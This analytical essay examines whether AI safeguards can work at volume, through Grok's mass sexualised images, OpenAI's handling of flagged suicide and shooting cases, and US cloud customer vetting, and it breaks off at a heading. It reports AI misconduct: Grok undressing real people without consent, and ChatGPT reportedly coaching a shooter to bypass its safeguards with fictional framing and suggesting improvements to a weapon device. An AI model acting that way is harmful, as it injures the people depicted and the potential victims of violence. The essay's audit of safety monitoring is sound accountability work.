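Because Grok posted these pictures publicly, outsiders could count them. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, New York Times, 2026) reported that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from 31 December to 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. Interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini.

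Three groups used AI models to estimate how many of the images were sexual. In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) examined 20,000 images for AI Forensics, a European non-profit. Conger and colleagues used one model to find pictures of women and another to classify those pictures as sexual or not. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, took a random sample. The Decoder reports CCDH's results in *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

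| Counted by | Period | Images examined | What counted | Share | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis | 53% | None given |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January (images examined: 1–7 January) | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% | 1.8 million |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000 | Sexualised images of anyone, including people in swimwear | 65% | 3.0 million |

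The shares differ partly because the definitions differ. None requires that the person shown objected, so some of the images may show people who asked for them. But 95% of posts mentioning Grok in Bouchaud's data were replies, nearly all from someone other than the original poster.

CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, which it scaled up to about 23,000. With so few images, the true figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000 from sampling error alone. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which makes the estimate sound firmer than it is. CCDH's definition may also be broader than the legal one.

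These researchers had to build a rough form of output screening to count the images. Conger and colleagues sorted 525,000 images, slightly more than Grok was posting in an average day. xAI could have run similar models on each picture before posting it, but it would first have needed to measure their error rates.

### How X and xAI responded

The companies responded in stages:

- By 3 January, Grok's account had posted that "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them", as Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, reported. Musk wrote that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it.
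- On 8 or 9 January, X limited Grok's image tools to paying subscribers. The separate Grok app still generated pictures for free, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026).
- On 14 or 15 January, X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The German broadcaster DW reported that this applied to subscribers too, and that X would block all users from generating such images in places where they are illegal.
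- In April, after NBC reported that people were still creating sexual deepfakes with Grok, X said it strictly prohibited using its tools to undress real people.

None of these statements blamed the volume of requests. Understaffing may be a better explanation. Vergnolle cites a Washington Post report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the service had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users.

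### What changed after the restrictions

The restrictions created an unplanned before-and-after comparison. According to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), the share of Grok's images on X that showed people in minimal attire fell from about half to less than 10% by 13–14 January.

It is hard to know how much of this drop a filter caused. Verified users made 22% of the images before X restricted the tools to subscribers and virtually all of them afterwards, so different people were now making the requests. The drop also came before, or just as, X announced the wider ban. Either xAI had already begun to block requests, or subscribers were asking for different things. An auditor would need daily counts of requests and refusals to tell which.

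The restrictions had less effect away from Grok's public account. Nine Reuters reporters gave the chatbot fully clothed photos of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised versions, often saying that the person pictured had not consented. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) in late January. With so few requests, the drop could be due to chance.

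When given the same or nearly identical requests, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused them all. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, roughly ten times Grok's estimated number of monthly users, so Grok's volume cannot explain why it complied.

Later tests found other gaps. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* reports that a journalist at The Verge found Grok would still undress men. WIRED's *Grok Is Still Hosting Sexualized Deepfakes of Famous Women* (2026) describes hundreds of public links to Grok creations, dozens of which led to sexualised images or videos. The links were undated, so some of the material may have been old. The material became unavailable after WIRED contacted the companies.

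### Willner's filter

In *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale*, Willner (2026) describes how he built his filter. He explained what he wanted to catch and supplied real requests from X, and software from his company, Zentropi, turned these into a working filter. The first solid draft took 30 minutes and refining it took another 30. That hour excludes collecting the examples, which took him longer than drafting the policy.

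The filter checks the user's request before Grok makes a picture. It flags attempts to undress or sexualise a real person in an existing photo, but not requests for new pictures of fictional characters. Willner says it recognises one-word commands, euphemisms, hypothetical questions and requests in several languages.

The filter runs on CoPE, an open model with 9 billion parameters that Willner says takes less than 200 milliseconds per check on one consumer graphics card. At its busiest, Grok posted an average of about 490,000 images a day. Checking that many requests at 0.2 seconds each would take one card about 27 hours, so two cards could handle an average day in that period. At an assumed $2 an hour per card, this would cost about $54 a day. Traffic peaks and requests that produced no image would add to the cost, but even ten times as much would be small for a company of xAI's size.

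The technical paper on CoPE gives the speed on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip. A consumer card may be slower, though xAI would have little reason to use one.

### Following a written rule

A conventional classifier learns a rule from labelled examples. If a company changes its definition of hate speech, people have to relabel the examples and engineers have to retrain the classifier, which can take months. CoPE instead takes a written policy and the text to be checked, and outputs 1 or 0 depending on whether the text fits the policy, so a company can change the rule by editing the policy.

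General-purpose language models can also take a policy as input, but they may fall back on what they have already learned about offensive content. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) dealt with this in *CoPE* by training their model on policies that contradict one another. The same insult might break a policy that forbids any slight against a long list of groups, but not one that forbids only violent threats against a few. A model that relied on what hate speech usually looks like would get one of these cases wrong, so the model being trained has to use the wording of the policy.

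This works only if the policies are clear. To find ambiguities, the researchers had a language model reword each policy, then used an automated tool to label the same texts under both versions. They reviewed the texts that received different labels and rewrote the policy until the labels almost always matched. Willner concedes that a rule such as "this feels creepy" may be too vague for a machine to apply.

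### How accurate is it?

Willner's article gives no error rates. He had tried the filter on only one dataset, and he expects it to be somewhat less accurate on others. He also sells such tools, so he benefits if people believe they work. But the filter is public, so anyone can test it.

Chakrabarti and colleagues do publish results for CoPE itself. On hate speech, they compared it with GPT-4o and with two classifiers whose categories were fixed in advance, using their own test and an outside benchmark called Ethos. These are the F1 scores:

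| Model | Own test | Ethos |
|---|---|---|
| CoPE | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.74 | 0.83 |

CoPE has a large lead over the fixed classifiers on its makers' test but almost none on Ethos. The makers labelled their test in much the same way as CoPE's training data, which may have helped CoPE. Ethos uses one definition of hate speech, so it does not test CoPE's main advantage, the ability to apply a new rule without retraining.

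Accuracy also varied by subject. CoPE had 96% precision and 83% recall for sexual content, but 69% and 78% for harassment. All the tests were in English, and Willner acknowledges that performance in other languages is hard to confirm. Zentropi has since released a newer version, and OpenAI offers gpt-oss-safeguard, an open model that also takes a written policy.

Independent evidence comes mainly from tests of general-purpose models, such as the Bluesky study, and none of these tests covers requests to undress people. Suppose a filter catches 83% of such requests and wrongly flags 5% of all others. If half of the requests are abusive, as they may have been in early January, 94% of its flags are correct. If users then give up and only 1% of requests are abusive, only 14% of its flags are correct. A filter built during a surge in abuse can therefore look much better than it will later, so the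 provider should test it again once the abuse subsides.

CoPE also processes only text, so it cannot detect whether the photo shows a child or a cartoon character. A user whose request is refused can also try different wording. A second check on the finished picture, like those the researchers used to count the images, would catch some of what CoPE missed.

### What a prototype proves

A provider can easily say that a filter would be too slow or too expensive when nobody outside the company has built one. Once an outsider has built a working prototype, the provider needs to explain why it would fail on real traffic, and the provider holds the data that could show this.

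Willner goes further and concludes that platforms which fail to prevent this abuse have "decided not to", but his filter does not show why xAI lacked one. The evidence that xAI could have acted sooner is that it introduced restrictions within about two weeks of the surge.

To make this kind of test more convincing, an outsider should:

- collect a random sample of image requests, including harmless ones, because only those reveal the false-positive rate;
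- have people label some requests that played no part in building the filter;
- report recall and the false-positive rate for each major language;
- publish the policy and the test results, so that the provider can repeat the test on its own traffic.

Such a test requires access to real requests, which were public on X but are private on most chatbots. Even public data can be hard to collect. Marsh says in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research into these images by his organisation, AlgorithmWatch. Musk sued CCDH in 2023 over an earlier project that used data from X. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January 2026.

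### Investigations in Britain, the EU and the United States

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the case was still open on 14 October, when the regulator narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom had not issued a provisional finding by then. It can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The law requires "proportionate" measures against illegal content, so the low cost of a filter like Willner's is relevant.

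In February, Ofcom (2026) said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, because the Online Safety Act does not cover everything that chatbots generate. The law therefore had the same gap as X's restrictions. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, opened a separate investigation into X and xAI.

The European Commission opened its own investigation into X under the Digital Services Act on 26 January, and the investigation was still pending in early December. The Act requires X to assess the risks its service creates, but Vergnolle found that X had not assessed Grok in any of its three annual reports. In one of them, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". An EU ban on AI tools that undress people in images took effect in December.

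California's attorney general opened an investigation into xAI on 14 January, and a class action followed in federal court there in March. Vergnolle also cites a complaint alleging that xAI failed to adopt "industry-standard guardrails". The Reuters test supports that allegation to some extent, since three of Grok's main competitors refused every request.

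## ChatGPT: finding dangerous conversations and acting on them

A filter like Willner's refuses a forbidden request as soon as it detects it. When a user seems to be planning a suicide or a shooting, the provider also has to decide whether someone should read the conversation, and then whether to close the account, alert a relative or call the police.

Finding dangerous conversations and acting on them have different limits. Detection depends on recall, false alarms and computing costs, while action depends on how many reviewers a company employs, how much evidence it wants before intervening, and how much harm a mistaken intervention would do. In two disputes over OpenAI's ChatGPT, one about a teenager's suicide in California and the other about a mass shooting in Canada, the company's automated systems reportedly flagged the user, and critics say the company then did too little.

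### From an automated flag to a call to the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, describes a process with up to five steps:

1. Automated systems analyse what users write and how they behave. They include classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and software that compares files with known harmful material.
2. Trained reviewers read each flagged conversation in context, including the messages around it and any pattern in the user's behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, find a violation or ask for a closer look.
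3. If the violation is serious enough, OpenAI closes the account. It also tries to close the user's other accounts and stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal.
4. In a "limited subset of cases", OpenAI investigates in more depth and assesses the risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.
5. If OpenAI finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to other people, it notifies the police.

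This is a cascade, but mistakes in its later steps do more harm, since a mistaken referral can send armed officers to someone's home. OpenAI's account includes no figures for flags, reviews, bans or referrals.

OpenAI had published a shorter description eight months earlier, *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), in which the reviewers were "a small team" that could ban accounts. The company was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy, and relied on ChatGPT to direct people to helplines. Since autumn 2025, parents who link their account to their teenager's may receive an alert if the system and human reviewers detect signs of acute distress, but they can't read the conversation. In April 2026 OpenAI was preparing a similar feature that would let adults name a trusted contact.

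Police can also request information from OpenAI. A policy in force since January 2026 requires a warrant or its equivalent before OpenAI gives US authorities the content of conversations, except in emergencies involving a risk of death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2026). An auditor should count these requests separately, because they don't show how often OpenAI contacts the police on its own initiative.

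### Could people review a million users a week?

OpenAI's October 2025 estimates of mental health emergencies also covered suicide. About 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The company also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. The estimates did not cover people who might be planning to hurt others.

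Reviewing 1.2 million users for five minutes each would take 100,000 hours a week, the work of 2,500 full-time reviewers. TikTok has more moderators than that for the EU alone. At an assumed $40 an hour, the reviewers would cost about $208 million a year. The American Bazaar's *OpenAI unveils new safety system to prevent misuse of customer data* (2026) gives OpenAI's revenue for the second quarter of 2026 as $6.7 billion. At that rate, $208 million is about 0.8% of a year's revenue.

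The number of users would not make the review impossible, although OpenAI loses money and false alarms could multiply the work several times. A team of 50 could handle only 24,000 users a week, or 2% of the total, but OpenAI chooses the size of its team. The stronger objection is that 2,500 strangers would read some of the most private conversations of more than a million people every week.

### Reports of child sexual abuse material

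AI companies do publish counts for one kind of action, reporting apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit that passes reports on to the police. US law requires them to report any such material they find. OpenAI sent 75,027 reports in the first half of 2025, about 79 times the 947 it sent in the first half of 2024. Its number of users grew far less than that. OpenAI told WIRED that more of its products had begun to accept images and that it had invested in its capacity to review and act on reports.

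Amazon sent far more reports. NCMEC received over a million AI-related reports in 2025, and Bloomberg reported that the vast majority came from Amazon, which had found the material while checking its models' training data. But Amazon did not say where the material came from, so NCMEC found the reports of little use to the police. Amazon also said it had deliberately set a broad threshold, which produces many false alarms. An auditor therefore needs to know how many of a company's reports the police could use, as well as how many it sent.

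### The Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege in their complaint that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. They say the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April, and that OpenAI did not alert them or stop the conversations.

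OpenAI denies responsibility. In its response to the suit, it said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had circumvented its safeguards.

If the parents' figures are right, the software detected the danger. A company that ignored every flag below 90% confidence would still have had 23 on this one account, and counting flags by account takes almost no computation. Outsiders don't know how many other accounts had as many. Two or three reviewers could have read them all if there were 1,000 a week, but a small team would have had to choose among them if there were a million. OpenAI can count these accounts, so it could show how many there were.

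The word "flagged" is also ambiguous. It may mean that the software alerted someone, or only that it recorded a score. To judge what OpenAI knew, a court would have to establish when the software calculated the scores and who, if anyone, received them.

On the day the parents sued, OpenAI said that when its systems fail to block something, the classifier has usually underestimated how serious the content is. That doesn't fit a ChatGPT account with 23 messages flagged at more than 90% confidence. OpenAI's other explanation, that ChatGPT's safety training can weaken over a long conversation, fits better. OpenAI's policy of not referring self-harm cases to the police would have applied no matter how well the classifier worked.

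In 2026 OpenAI began giving ChatGPT short safety summaries that carry relevant warning signs from one conversation to the next. OpenAI found that safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. Without the starting rates, nobody outside the company can tell how many unsafe responses remained. The summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so ChatGPT may sometimes carry a mistake about a user into later conversations. The summaries also affect only ChatGPT's answers and do not bring in another person.

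### Tumbler Ridge: what OpenAI detected and decided

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She shot her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, before killing herself. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that 27 other people were injured.

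OpenAI's automated system had flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025, about eight months earlier. According to CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, the flagged conversations described scenarios involving gun violence. Reviewers considered whether the account broke OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account but did not contact the police. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that this was because the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

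The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen OpenAI employees debated what to do. Some wanted to contact the Canadian police, but OpenAI's leaders decided against it, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, an article by Edelson, a law firm that represents the Raine family.

Automated detection therefore worked, at least the first time. Despite the volume of ChatGPT's traffic, the system picked out this account and a dozen people discussed it. Whether their decision was reasonable depends partly on how many similar accounts OpenAI saw that year. If there were thousands, and almost none of the users went on to hurt anyone, this account may not have stood out.

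OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who return, but it missed Van Rootselaar's second account, which OpenAI found only after her name became public. In this case, the success of abuse monitoring depended on customer vetting.

Output screening may have failed too. The magazine Mother Jones, citing unnamed sources, reported that ChatGPT had advised the Tumbler Ridge shooter to get around its safeguards by presenting shootings as fictional or hypothetical. It also reportedly praised an ammunition device she had 3D-printed and suggested improvements. The Canadian Press's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) summarises both reports.

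### What OpenAI changed

By late February 2026, OpenAI had relaxed its criteria for calling the police. A user no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of an attack for OpenAI to see a risk of imminent violence. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 "if it were discovered today". She also promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users, and periodic checks of the automated systems' thresholds.

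O'Leary said only that OpenAI had introduced the new criteria "several months ago", and Global News asked the company for the exact date. The date matters because, if OpenAI had the criteria before the shooting, it could have applied them to accounts it had already reviewed, including Van Rootselaar's.

*Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reported that in March, Solomon asked OpenAI to reconsider every message it had flagged in the past year and decide again whether to refer it to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). If the flags came from 100,000 accounts and each account took ten minutes to review, the work would occupy about eight people for a year.

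In April, Solomon said that Canada's AI safety institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was preparing a report, according to meadowlakeNOW's *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). The institute would also need case records to find out what employees did, because protocols only describe what they should do.

Later that month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police. Victims' families then sued. In one complaint quoted by Michigan Public (2026), the plaintiff alleges that OpenAI built GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT for much of 2025, to reinforce violent thoughts instead of challenging them.

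British Columbia's government sued OpenAI in September, alleging that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). Whether a call could have prevented it depends on what the police would have found in June 2025 and what they could lawfully have done. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, also said that OpenAI had refused to share the shooter's chat history with the government (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

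On 3 December a federal judge in California ordered the release of most of the conversations by 8 December, but not those about weapons and explosives. OpenAI had cited Canadian privacy law, the police investigation and a US law on electronic communications, but the judge found that none of these justified secrecy. The Canadian Press notes that neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy. The conversations may show how clear the warning signs were, but OpenAI would have to disclose separately how many other users gave similar signs.

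### The state suits of October 2026

Eight US states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), they mainly allege that OpenAI presented its products as safe, particularly to parents, when they were harmful.

These suits address monitoring mostly indirectly. The states allege that ChatGPT has assisted with violence and suicide or failed to discourage them, that users can easily get around some of its guardrails, and that whistleblowers had given OpenAI reason to know of the dangers. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent and of doing too little to identify which users are children.

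These demands conflict somewhat, because OpenAI needs information about its users to recognise a child or a person in danger. It could meet both by collecting only what it needs for safety and using it for nothing else. The suits also make it harder for any provider to argue that safeguards cannot work at its volume, since it would have to explain why it advertised as safe a product it believed it could not monitor.

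### The harm that monitoring can do

Al-Sibai reported for the technology site Futurism that many people were furious when OpenAI revealed in August 2025 that it scanned conversations and might report users to the police. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, the company told the Globe and Mail that referring users too often could distress young people if officers turned up unannounced. This concern is serious, even though it also helps OpenAI defend its decision. A visit from armed police can be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis, and people who fear one may stop talking about their violent or suicidal thoughts.

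Planned violence is rare, so the base-rate effect applies to referrals too, whatever the size of the service. Suppose that one in a million of ChatGPT's 800 million users, or 800 people, is planning serious violence, and that OpenAI refers 80% of them to the police, along with one in 100,000 of everyone else. The police would receive 640 correct referrals and about 8,000 mistaken ones, so roughly 93% of their visits would be to people who had planned nothing. If OpenAI wrongly referred only one user in a million, that share would still be 56%.

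Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor, argued in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* that AI companies should be more open about how they handle such cases instead of referring more of them to police. CIPPIC notes that the law does not say what a company in Canada must do once it has detected a danger. OpenAI therefore set its own threshold, and could change it without telling anyone when.

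Human review intrudes on users' privacy even if nobody calls the police. In September 2026 two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. OpenAI says its safety reviewers have limited access, work in secure systems and must keep what they read confidential.

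Companies may have people read conversations to improve a model as well as to catch abuse, so an auditor should ask who reads them, why, and how many they read. If the allegation is true, OpenAI could hardly argue that it has too many conversations for people to review. It would instead have to justify how much its reviewers read and explain whether users had agreed to it.

### Private Safety Processing

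In August 2026 OpenAI previewed a system that looks for misuse without letting its employees read the conversations. It is for business customers who use OpenAI's models through their own software under Zero Data Retention, an arrangement in which OpenAI keeps neither the prompts nor the answers. The company's earlier checks for these customers assess each interaction separately, so someone who develops malware in small steps across several conversations could escape notice.

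OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains how Private Safety Processing is meant to solve this. The conversations stay on computers the customer controls. OpenAI is also developing a version that stores them on its own computers, encrypted with keys only the customer holds. In both versions, software looks for patterns across related interactions. When it finds a risk, OpenAI learns only the category and severity of the alert. The customer receives the full alert and can choose to share the conversations, for example to appeal. The exception is images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for manual review.

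For its most capable models, Anthropic instead keeps business customers' data for 30 days and lets a small group of approved employees review it. The American Bazaar reports that Anthropic records every review in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) presents this policy and OpenAI's as competing approaches.

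Anthropic's reviewers can correct false alarms, and an auditor could use the company's log to count how often people read customers' data. OpenAI's employees cannot check an alert unless the customer cooperates. A customer guilty of misuse has no reason to cooperate, and an innocent one may have promised its own clients confidentiality. OpenAI may then have to use a category and a severity rating to decide whether to cut the customer off.

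However, OpenAI's customers could test the system themselves. They have the alerts and the conversations, so they can calculate what share of the alerts are correct. They could also estimate recall by sampling conversations that the system did not flag, or by planting test cases. An auditor could combine results from several customers.

OpenAI's promise that its employees cannot read the conversations would be harder to check, because an outsider would need to examine the software and how it handles the encryption keys. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted in August that the technical details were not public, though OpenAI planned to publish a paper on them in September. OpenAI's announcement includes no error rates or costs.

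Private Safety Processing shows that OpenAI considers it feasible to search for patterns across conversations without employees reading them. It doesn't cover the consumer version of ChatGPT, which Raine and Van Rootselaar used.

### Counting what happens after a flag

To test a volume claim about monitoring, an auditor should ask for counts at every step from detection to action, and for the time each step takes:

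| Step | What to count | Delay to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Automated detection | Messages and accounts flagged, by type of harm and level of confidence | From message to flag |
| Human review | Flagged accounts that someone read, and those that nobody read | From flag to review |
| Account closure | Bans, successful appeals, and banned users who returned | From review to ban, and from a user's return to its discovery |
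| In-depth investigation | Cases investigated, and the reasons for dismissing them | From review to decision |
| Alerting someone else | Alerts to parents or trusted contacts, and referrals to police in each country | From first flag to alert |
| Outcome | Referrals that police found credible, and attacks by users whom the provider had flagged but not referred | From referral to police response |

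The counts would show at which stage the provider drops cases. Suppose a provider flags 100,000 accounts for violence in a year, has people read 20,000 of them and refers 100 to the police. Nobody read the other 80,000, so the provider has too few reviewers or a detector that raises too many false alarms. If people had read all 100,000 and referred only 100, the number of referrals would reflect the provider's threshold for contacting the police, not its capacity to review accounts. Only the first case could support a claim that volume prevents safeguards from working, and the provider would still have to explain why it could not hire more reviewers or improve the detector.

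Measuring delays can uncover problems that counts miss. A provider could truthfully report that it reviewed every flagged account even if the reviews took three weeks, which would be too late for many people in danger. In Van Rootselaar's case, about eight months passed between the flag and OpenAI's first contact with the police. Reviewers had considered her account at the start of that period, so a larger review team would not by itself have shortened the delay. Changing the criteria earlier might have, if OpenAI had then reviewed its old cases again.

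## The proposed US rule on identifying cloud customers

Closing an account achieves little if the user can open another, as Jesse Van Rootselaar did with ChatGPT. Customer vetting should make that harder. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed requiring companies that rent out computing power over the internet to vet their customers. The US Chamber of Commerce replied that such checks cost too much and would not stop criminals.

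### What the department proposed

The proposal covered "infrastructure as a service" (IaaS), in which a customer rents processing power, storage or networks and runs its own software on them. Foreign hackers rent US servers to launch attacks, then move to other servers before investigators can trace them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have required every US cloud provider to collect each customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and IP addresses. The provider would have had to verify the identity of each foreign customer and, if the customer was a company, of anyone who controlled it or owned at least 25% of it. Providers would have had to keep the records for two years after a customer closed or last used the account, and their foreign resellers would have had to run similar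 checks.

Providers could use any methods that gave them a "reasonable belief" about who each foreign customer was. A provider with a good enough programme against abuse could apply for an exemption.

The proposal would also have required providers to report any foreign customer who used their computers to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The department planned to define such models later. Until then, President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI set the threshold at 10^26 calculations. At a realistic speed, that much training would take one Nvidia H100 chip about 70 million hours and cost around $140 million at an assumed $2 an hour. A provider can find a customer who spends that much without searching millions of accounts.

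### What became of the proposal

The Department of Commerce accepted comments until 29 April 2024. In *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, the law firm Akin Gump expected a final rule to follow. But in January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's order, one of the two orders behind the proposal. A policy database's copy of the department's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*, collected that March, lists the rule as neither enacted nor finalised.

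The department has since regulated some cloud customers through export licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, restricts the supply of advanced chips to overseas data centres that give companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo remote access to a lot of computing power. Data centres and chip exporters must investigate their customers, including who owns them. Before the rule took effect, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, US export controls did not stop data centres from renting out chips remotely to customers in places where shipping the same chips would have required a licence.

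The new rule applies only above 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. The 2024 proposal would have applied to a foreign customer who rented a single small server.

### The Chamber of Commerce's objection

The Chamber's members include global cloud companies. In the Chamber's comments, its vice president for cyber policy, Voci (2024), called identity checks costly, burdensome and "ineffective at reducing abuse of IaaS at scale". He urged the government to revise or withdraw the order that called for them.

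His strongest argument is that the checks depend on criminals telling the truth. Skilled attackers, particularly those working for governments, often take over a legitimate customer's account, so they appear to be that customer. The proposal made such deception easier because it required providers to verify only foreign customers. An attacker who convincingly posed as an American would have avoided verification.

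Attackers also move faster than a compliance department can. Voci cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that in 2023 intruders took an average of 62 minutes to spread from the first computer they broke into, and two minutes in the fastest case. By the time investigators request a customer's records, the attacker may have abandoned the account.

The checks could also harm American providers. Foreign competitors generally don't verify identities, so customers who dislike the process could switch to one of them. European regulators already worry that US authorities can obtain data from American cloud companies, and a new store of identity records would add to that worry. Providers would also have to fund new compliance teams with money they could otherwise spend on detecting attacks.

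Others agreed with parts of this. The i2Coalition (2024), which mostly represents small and medium-sized hosting and cloud companies, expressed "grave concerns" about the effect on businesses and users' privacy. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, supported the government's goal but argued that the proposed measures would not achieve it.

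Microsoft, one of the largest cloud providers, had viewed customer vetting more favourably. *Governing AI*, a policy paper it published in May 2023, recommended that companies offering powerful AI models for sensitive uses know who their customers are. Microsoft mainly sells to businesses and already knows many of them, so it would find such a duty easier to meet than a small hosting company would.

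The Chamber uses "at scale" to refer to the amount of abuse, not the number of customers. It objects both that identity checks cost too much and that criminals can easily get past them. These arguments need different evidence, because checks that cost too much might still work. Checks that criminals can easily get past would be a poor safeguard even if they were free, whether a provider had a thousand customers or ten million.

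### How much would the checks cost?

The department estimated that the rule would cost the industry between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide mainly because the department did not know how many companies the rule would affect. Its low estimate assumes 25 providers, and its high estimate adds 1,812 telecommunications resellers, most of which probably don't sell cloud services.

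The department allowed 20 minutes of an operations manager's time for each new account. At $118 an hour, including benefits and overheads, that comes to $39. The department assumed that each company would open only 100 to 1,000 accounts a year that needed checking.

This is probably far too few for the biggest providers, and it leaves out existing customers, whom the rule would also have covered. The Chamber could therefore reasonably say that the department underestimated the work. But if a large provider opened a million such accounts a year, checking them at $39 each would cost $39 million. That is less than 0.04% of the $107.6 billion in sales that Amazon reported for its cloud business in 2024.

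A large provider would also automate most of the work. Stripe, a payments company, has advertised a price of $1.50 for comparing a photo of an identity document with a selfie, so a million checks would cost $1.5 million. This retail price includes Stripe's profit but excludes the cost of dealing with people who fail the check.

Small providers have a better case, because much of the cost is fixed. In the department's high estimate, about 58% of the total is for work that does not depend on the number of customers, such as writing and updating the identification programme. This work costs each company an average of about $54,500 a year, which is about $55 per new customer for a company with 1,000 of them and about five cents for one with a million. Voci stresses the burden on small companies and new entrants, and the department's figures support him. But a provider with many customers pays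 less per customer, which is the opposite of a volume claim.

### What banks' experience shows

US banks have had to verify their customers' identities for more than 20 years. Voci argues that the government should not compare cloud companies with banks, because only banks have international standards for identity checks. Yet he cites the size of banks' compliance teams as evidence of what the rule would cost. If banks are too different from cloud companies to show that identity checks would work, they are also weak evidence of what the checks would cost.

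The Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large US banks, surveyed 19 banks about this work for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). The banks employed more than 14,000 people to comply with rules on money laundering and sanctions, and spent about $2.4 billion a year. They reviewed about 16 million alerts and sent the government around 640,000 reports of suspicious activity. If each report came from one alert, about 96% of alerts did not lead to a report. Law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of the reports.

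The banks want lighter rules, so they have a reason to publicise these figures. An alert that leads to no report also may not be a false alarm, since the reviewer may have missed something. But the 96% is close to the 90–95% or more that the banking industry usually quotes as the share of false alarms.

Most of these alerts come from monitoring transactions, not from checking identities when a customer opens an account. The figures are therefore a warning about abuse monitoring, where most alarms are false because offences are rare, but they are little help in estimating the cost of asking a new customer for a passport. Opponents of identity checks who quote the $2.4 billion are citing the cost of a much larger system.

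### Can criminals get past the checks?

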